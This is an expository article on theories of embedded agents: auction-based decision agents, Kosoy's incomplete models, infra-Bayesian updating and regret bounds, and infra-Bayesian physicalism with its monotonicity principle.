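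Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that none is permanently excluded. In one version, hypothesis number *i* receives 1/(*t* *i*²) in round *t*. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but very slowly. In the first million rounds, all hypotheses together receive about 24. Since they can't lose more than they have received, the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by at most 0.000024 per round on average.

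The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. If it had the same amount, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, always recommend a different one and predict a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

This approach differs from Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, which looks for the best program for a given machine. Oesterheld and colleagues say that bounded optimality avoids the paradoxes by moving the decision from the agent to its designer, who may face the same paradoxes. They add that boundedly optimal programs are generally hard to design. The auction can be built for any suitable list of hypotheses, but it guarantees sensible behaviour only in the limit.

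### What kind of decisions it makes

Newcomb's problem is a standard test for decision theories. A reliable predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box, which holds a small prize. The new agents learn to take only the closed box, as evidential decision theory recommends. When an agent tests a hypothesis that recommends this choice and promises the large prize, the agent gets the prize, because the predictor foresees the tests too. In Garrabrant's example, the predictor can't foresee exploration, so taking the five doesn't guarantee the bonus and this argument doesn't apply.

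Researchers often judge a learning agent by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what the best option would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues object to this measure with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the payoffs depend on *p*, the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 1/4 + *p*/2, and option 2 pays *p*/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that minimizes regret always takes option 2, which brings its regret to zero but earns it only 0.25.

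When two of these agents play a game repeatedly, they can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee by itself. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect, two agents can learn to cooperate nearly always, even though each cares only about the present round. They can also learn many worse patterns, and the theory doesn't determine which pattern they learn, just as the conditions on a reflective oracle allow several equilibria.

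The proof relies on a rather contrived arrangement in which the agents cooperate in most rounds and test ambitious hypotheses only in special rounds when the opponent plays the most damaging reply. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises a reward of 1 is therefore tested only against defection, earns 0.25 and gets a bad record. This shows that cooperation is compatible with the two conditions, but not that agents built separately would end up cooperating.

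Requiring endless testing is also a problem when mistakes are permanent, because a hypothesis that recommends a fatal action and promises a high reward must be tested like any other. The theory assumes that another decision always follows, so it has no counterpart to the traps that made exploration dangerous for AIXI. The agents also care only about the present reward, so they don't plan ahead as AIXI does.

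Oesterheld and colleagues considered the more direct approach of maximizing expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities, but rejected it because of the problem with untaken actions. Random exploration would help, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require an agent to randomize. They conjecture that one of their agents could be built from a logical inductor combined with pseudorandom choices. They leave open whether their conditions could be strengthened so that the agent's estimates become coherent as a logical inductor's prices do.

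## Can an agent learn when none of its hypotheses is true?

Reflective AIXI achieves realizability by enlarging its hypothesis class to include the other agents. The alternative is to use hypotheses that don't have to describe the whole environment. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, points out that realizability requires the environment to be simpler than its observer. An embedded agent can't assume this, because it is part of its environment. But a very complicated world can still have some simple features that an agent could learn.

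Kosoy's hypotheses are "incomplete models". Each is a convex set of probability distributions, which means that it contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it. An incomplete model is true if the real distribution lies anywhere in the set, so one can be true even when all of the agent's complete descriptions of the world are false. The agent still needs one of its incomplete models to be true, but this form of realizability is much easier to satisfy.

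### A bet with an unknown chance

Suppose a bet pays 1 with a probability that the agent knows only to be between 0.3 and 0.8, and the alternative is a sure 0.4. A Bayesian needs a prior over the possible probabilities. If the prior is uniform, the bet's expected payoff is 0.55 and the Bayesian takes it. An agent with an incomplete model has no such prior. It considers the worst case, where the expected payoff is 0.3, and takes the sure 0.4.

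The opposite bet pays 1 whenever the first one loses. Its probability of winning is between 0.2 and 0.7, so the agent again prefers a sure 0.4. No single probability justifies both choices, because the first requires the original bet to win with probability at most 0.4 and the second requires at least 0.6. The agent still values the two bets together at exactly 1, because it knows that one of them always wins.

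In 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, extended this idea to agents that act. They called the theory infra-Bayesianism and presented it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. For a hypothesis *M*, the agent chooses the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu\in M}\ \mathbb E_{\mu}^{\pi}[u]$$

where μ is one of the possibilities in *M* and *u* is the utility function. It is the same worst-case rule that Wyeth and Hutter apply to missing probability. Appel and Kosoy give the name Murphy to whatever picks the worst possibility. Murphy need not exist, and if nothing is working against the agent, it will usually do better than its guarantee.

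By the definition used here, infra-Bayesianism is a replacement for AIXI. It keeps the interface between agent and environment but drops the ordinary mixture of environments and no longer maximizes a single expected reward.

### A law about every second bit

An incomplete model can describe an infinite sequence of bits in which every even bit copies the one before it and the odd bits are arbitrary. The model contains every distribution under which each even bit equals its predecessor with probability 1. It includes distributions that make the odd bits fair coin flips, all zeros, or an encoding of the answers to the halting problem, without ranking one above another.

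A complete hypothesis has to give probabilities for the odd bits as well, and if no program generates those, every computable hypothesis is false. The bound on the log-loss of Solomonoff's mixture doesn't guarantee that it will learn the copying rule, because the bound applies to the total over all bits, so good forecasts of odd bits could offset bad forecasts of even ones. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane constructed a sequence on which the mixture fails. They used its forecasts to choose the odd bits, and at infinitely many even positions it gives the correct bit a probability that stays clearly below 1. They also proved that a normalized version, whose probabilities sum to one, learns every computable rule of this sort.

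Kosoy's forecaster learns the law through a betting market like the one in logical induction, where traders can profit from partial patterns. She gives each incomplete model a set of gamblers whose bets make money if the model is true. The forecaster sets its probabilities so that no gambler can win an unlimited amount, which forces the probability of a correct copy to approach 1.

Her theorem covers any countable list of incomplete models that meet a technical condition on how they are updated. With probability 1, the forecasts converge to every model in the list that contains the true distribution. This holds even if an adversary sees the forecasts before choosing the unconstrained bits. The theorem gives no speed of convergence, and its proof uses fixed-point theorems without providing a program that someone could run.

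Incomplete models can restrict probabilities too. In one of Kosoy's examples, a sensor with three possible readings gives a random one 30% of the time, so each reading has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is pointed at.

### The same law with a reflective oracle

A predictor can learn such laws without giving up the Bayesian mixture. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves this for a mixture over everything that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute. The proof compares the mixture with a hypothesis that copies the previous bit at even positions and uses the mixture's own forecast at odd positions. This hypothesis belongs to the class because the oracle lets a machine compute those forecasts. Solomonoff's mixture is harder to compute than its own hypotheses, so this step doesn't work for it.

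The mixture and the comparison hypothesis make the same forecast at odd positions, so they lose the same amount there. The comparison hypothesis loses nothing at even positions. If describing the comparison hypothesis takes 20 bits, including a fixed overhead, then the mixture's total log-loss on the even bits is at most 20 bits, whatever the odd bits are. The mixture can therefore give the correct copy a probability of one half or less at most 20 times.

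Kusum also covers rules that only keep the probability of the next bit between two computable limits. If *d*<sub>t</sub> is the distance between the forecast and the permitted interval at step *t*, then

$$2\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{t}d_t^2\Bigr]\le (K+C)\ln 2$$

where *K* is the length of the shortest program for the limits and *C* is a constant. If *K* + *C* is 20 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than 0.1 is at most 693.

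Unlike Kosoy's theorem, this result limits the total error, but it covers a narrower range of models and needs an oracle that no program can compute. It also applies only to prediction. Kusum proves no result for action, where a prior can keep an agent from ever testing its beliefs.

### How the agent updates

Appel and Kosoy show that the obvious way to update a set of distributions, applying Bayes's rule to each one separately, can make an agent abandon a good plan halfway through.

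In their example, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in. COPY gives a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. If the coin lands tails, REVERSE HEADS gives 0.5 whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, REVERSE HEADS gives 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". The agent should say "tails" when the coin lands tails, so the only open question is what it should say when the coin lands heads.

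| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the flip, the agent prefers to always say "tails". (Appel and Kosoy leave out policies that randomize, partly because the environment might be able to read or bias the agent's source of randomness.) Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments made this equally likely, so the agent can't use Bayes's rule to learn which one it is in. Each answer gets a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

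What it has forgotten is the utility it expected if the coin landed tails. That branch contributed 0.5 to the plan's value in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The infra-Bayesian update therefore keeps two things for each possibility: *m*, the unnormalized probabilities of the histories that are still possible, and *b*, the expected utility from histories that are now ruled out. The agent then maximizes

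$$\min_{(m,b)}\,\bigl[m(u)+b\bigr]$$

where *m*(*u*) is the utility weighted by *m*. In the example, saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 and 0.5 + 0.25. These are the numbers in the table, so the agent keeps to its plan. A final step rescales the values without changing their order.

The drawback of this consistency is that *b* depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done in situations that never arose, so two agents with different goals can draw different conclusions from the same observation. An AIXI agent's beliefs about its environment, by contrast, depend only on its prior and what it has observed.

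The theory also handles environments that respond to the agent's policy, as in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the open box holds a prize worth 0.1, and the closed box holds either a prize worth 0.9 or nothing. In one environment, the predictor expects the agent to take only the closed box and fills it. In the other, the predictor expects the agent to take both and leaves the closed box empty. If the prediction is wrong, the agent gets an enormous reward, which Appel and Kosoy call Nirvana. Murphy picks the environment that gives the agent the least reward, so he always picks the one with the correct prediction. Taking one box is then worth 0.9 and taking both is worth 0.1, so the agent takes one box.

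### What the regret theorems guarantee

An infra-Bayesian agent that starts with several hypotheses has to learn which of them is true. Its regret here compares the reward it gets with the reward it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis, rather than with the reward from the best option.

An agent now chooses many times between the earlier bet and a sure 0.4. If the true hypothesis puts the bet's chance of winning between 0.5 and 0.8, an agent that knew this could guarantee 0.5 per round. An agent that always takes the sure 0.4 therefore has a regret of 0.1 per round, or 100 after a thousand rounds. But if the true hypothesis is the original interval from 0.3 to 0.8, an agent that knew this could guarantee only 0.4. Always taking the sure payment then leads to no regret, even if the bet wins 70% of the time.

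Kosoy studies repeated choices of this kind in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). A bandit is a problem in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, like the levers of slot machines. She gives an algorithm called IUCB for bandits with a linear structure and proves upper limits on its regret, with a separate limit for problems with a positive gap, roughly a clear margin between the best option and the rest. She also proves lower limits, which show how regret must grow with certain features of the problem.

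*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends this work to worlds with changing states. In one family of hypotheses it defines, each state has one recommended action. If the agent takes that action, the expected reward plus a score for the next state is at least some fixed number. The hypothesis doesn't specify what the other actions would do. For example, someone might know that the left-hand corridor leads out of a building but not where the others go.

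These problems are much simpler than AIXI's. Each round of a bandit problem starts afresh, so a bad choice can't trap the agent. Infra-Bayesianism doesn't make exploration safe when an action could be fatal. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses the separate question of how much computation is needed.

### Finding oneself in the physical world

The agent so far still has AIXI's fixed interface. Kosoy and Appel (2021) remove it in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. They start from the fact that the laws of physics don't mention any particular observer. A hypothesis about an agent's percepts therefore also needs "bridge rules", which pick out the agent's camera from everything else in the universe and translate the state of the world into pixel values.

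Bridge rules add only a limited number of bits to a hypothesis, and Solomonoff's mixture soon makes up for these in prediction, but Kosoy and Appel argue that learning to act can take far longer than learning to predict. An agent that has to guess a 20-bit password to get any reward may need a million attempts. Bridge rules also distort what counts as simple. "All the pixels are black" is a short description in terms of percepts, although a covered camera is a very complicated event in physical terms. AIXI therefore gives appreciable weight to the hypothesis that the laws of nature change when somebody throws a towel over its camera.

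A physicalist hypothesis is a convex set of joint distributions over possible physical states and possible results of computations. Each possible result lists an output for every program under consideration. For example, a hypothesis may link the lights on a calculator to the value of 7 × 9.

A calculation called the bridge transform uses this to determine which programs the universe runs. The universe counts as running a program if the physical facts depend on the program's output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. If somebody enters it into a working calculator, the state of the world is compatible only with the answer 63. If the state of the world is also compatible with 16 or 42, nobody has computed 7 × 9, whether by laying out objects in a 7 by 9 grid or in any other way.

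The dependence can be partial. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3, since the lamp is on with probability at least 0.2 and off with probability at least 0.1 whatever the output. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the universe isn't running the program is then at most 0.3.

This doesn't work with ordinary probability distributions, because the transform then implies that nearly every program is running. To test whether the world depends on a program's output, the agent has to leave that output unspecified rather than assign it a probability.

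The agent's own source code is one of the programs. If the universe runs that code with a certain history as input, the agent experiences that history. So the agent locates itself by finding where the universe runs its code, and it doesn't need a bridge rule. A hypothesis may contain one copy of the agent, several or none. Utility depends on which computations run and on their results, so an agent can care about things it never observes.

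Kosoy and Appel prove that the theory gives the same values as the older one in suitable cases where the agent is separate from its environment. Their proofs cover finite sets of states and programs. They hadn't proved any regret bounds. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still describes the missing learning theory as the biggest gap, and says formal guarantees will need assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory. So although the theory can describe a world that tampers with the agent's memory, it may not guarantee anything about how the agent will do there.

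### More is never worse

Under the 2021 theory, an agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations. This odd consequence is called the monotonicity principle. The bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world might reveal it somewhere. An agent that assumes the worst therefore treats every bad computation as already running.

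In an example from the discussion of the 2021 post, an agent can have just two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green one. The green room is worth 1, the red room −1 and no experience at all 0. The agent has to allow for any experience it can't rule out.

| Experiences known to occur | Intended utility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 |
| Red only | −1 | −1 |
| Green only | 1 | 0 |
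| Both | 0 | 0 |

Under the intended utilities, adding the red room always makes things worse. In the last column it makes no difference, so the agent wouldn't try to prevent it. For a selfish agent, death is the worst possible outcome and an extra copy of itself can do no harm. Most people can imagine lives or worlds worse than nothing, but this agent can't act on such a preference.

Kosoy and Appel had several replies and weren't sure of any of them. Perhaps people aren't perfect physicalists. Perhaps they never fully believe in death, and are willing to risk it because they give some probability to an afterlife. Or perhaps one should accept the principle. In practice, they argued, an AI would rarely have to choose between destroying everything and something worse, and creating misery would usually use up resources it could spend on something good. But they admitted that an AI serving two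 people who dislike each other might build each a separate world, and one person's world might contain atrocities against a copy of the other.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* changes the mathematics instead. Its "conservative" bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as little as the hypothesis allows. A hypothesis can now imply that a program isn't running, and the monotonicity principle no longer holds.

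The change has its own drawback, because new information can add a possibility that the agent excluded when it knew less. Suppose a world has a single physical state and one program, whose output is 1 or 2. An agent that knows only this concludes that the universe doesn't run the program. If it then learns that the output is 1, the new transform implies that the universe does run it. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. Without a learning theory for physicalist agents, it is hard to tell whether they were right.

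### Does assuming the worst make an agent too cautious?

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the problem comes from worst-case reasoning, not from physicalism. It makes the moral assumption that each further identical copy of an experience matters less. Suppose the badness of *n* identical sufferings is the square root of *n*, and the agent can't rule out that a million copies already exist where it has never looked. One more would then add only 0.0005. In the worst case a small pleasure has no hidden copies, so it counts in full, and the agent would recklessly cause the suffering to get the pleasure. A commenter replies that the argument works only if the agent's hypotheses allow anything at all to be happening somewhere, which physicalism assumes but infra-Bayesianism in general does not.

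The more familiar complaint is that the agent misses good opportunities. It turns down a bet that wins 70% of the time because, as far as it knows, the chance could have been 30%. An infra-Bayesian agent can partly avoid this by putting an ordinary prior over its hypotheses and assuming the worst only within each one. Suppose it gives half its weight to the hypothesis that anything may happen, whatever it does. Every action then has a worst case of 0 under that hypothesis, so the agent's choice depends only on the hypotheses that share the other half of the weight.

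Experience also makes the agent bolder. As it finds that chairs don't collapse and floors don't give way, it gives more weight to hypotheses with laws that forbid such things. But this helps only if those laws are among its hypotheses. If the narrowest interval it considers for the bet is 0.3 to 0.8, a thousand wins in a row won't persuade it to give up the sure 0.4. The choice of hypotheses matters much as the choice of prior does for AIXI. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims an advantage over ordinary learners, but in worst-case performance, which these agents are designed for, so it doesn't answer the complaint about missed opportunities.

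Another commenter on the monotonicity post thinks pessimism is usually sensible, because random changes to a city or a human body nearly always make it worse. The exception is a situation that is already worse than chance. Random guessing on a test with five choices per question scores 20% on average, so random changes would improve an answer sheet with every answer wrong. Meteorites falling on a minefield would also make it safer. An agent that expects every uncertainty to turn out badly would be wrong in both cases. The commenter suggests measuring utility from the level that random disturbance would produce and having Murphy push towards that level instead of the worst outcome, but doesn't know how this would affect the theory's proofs.
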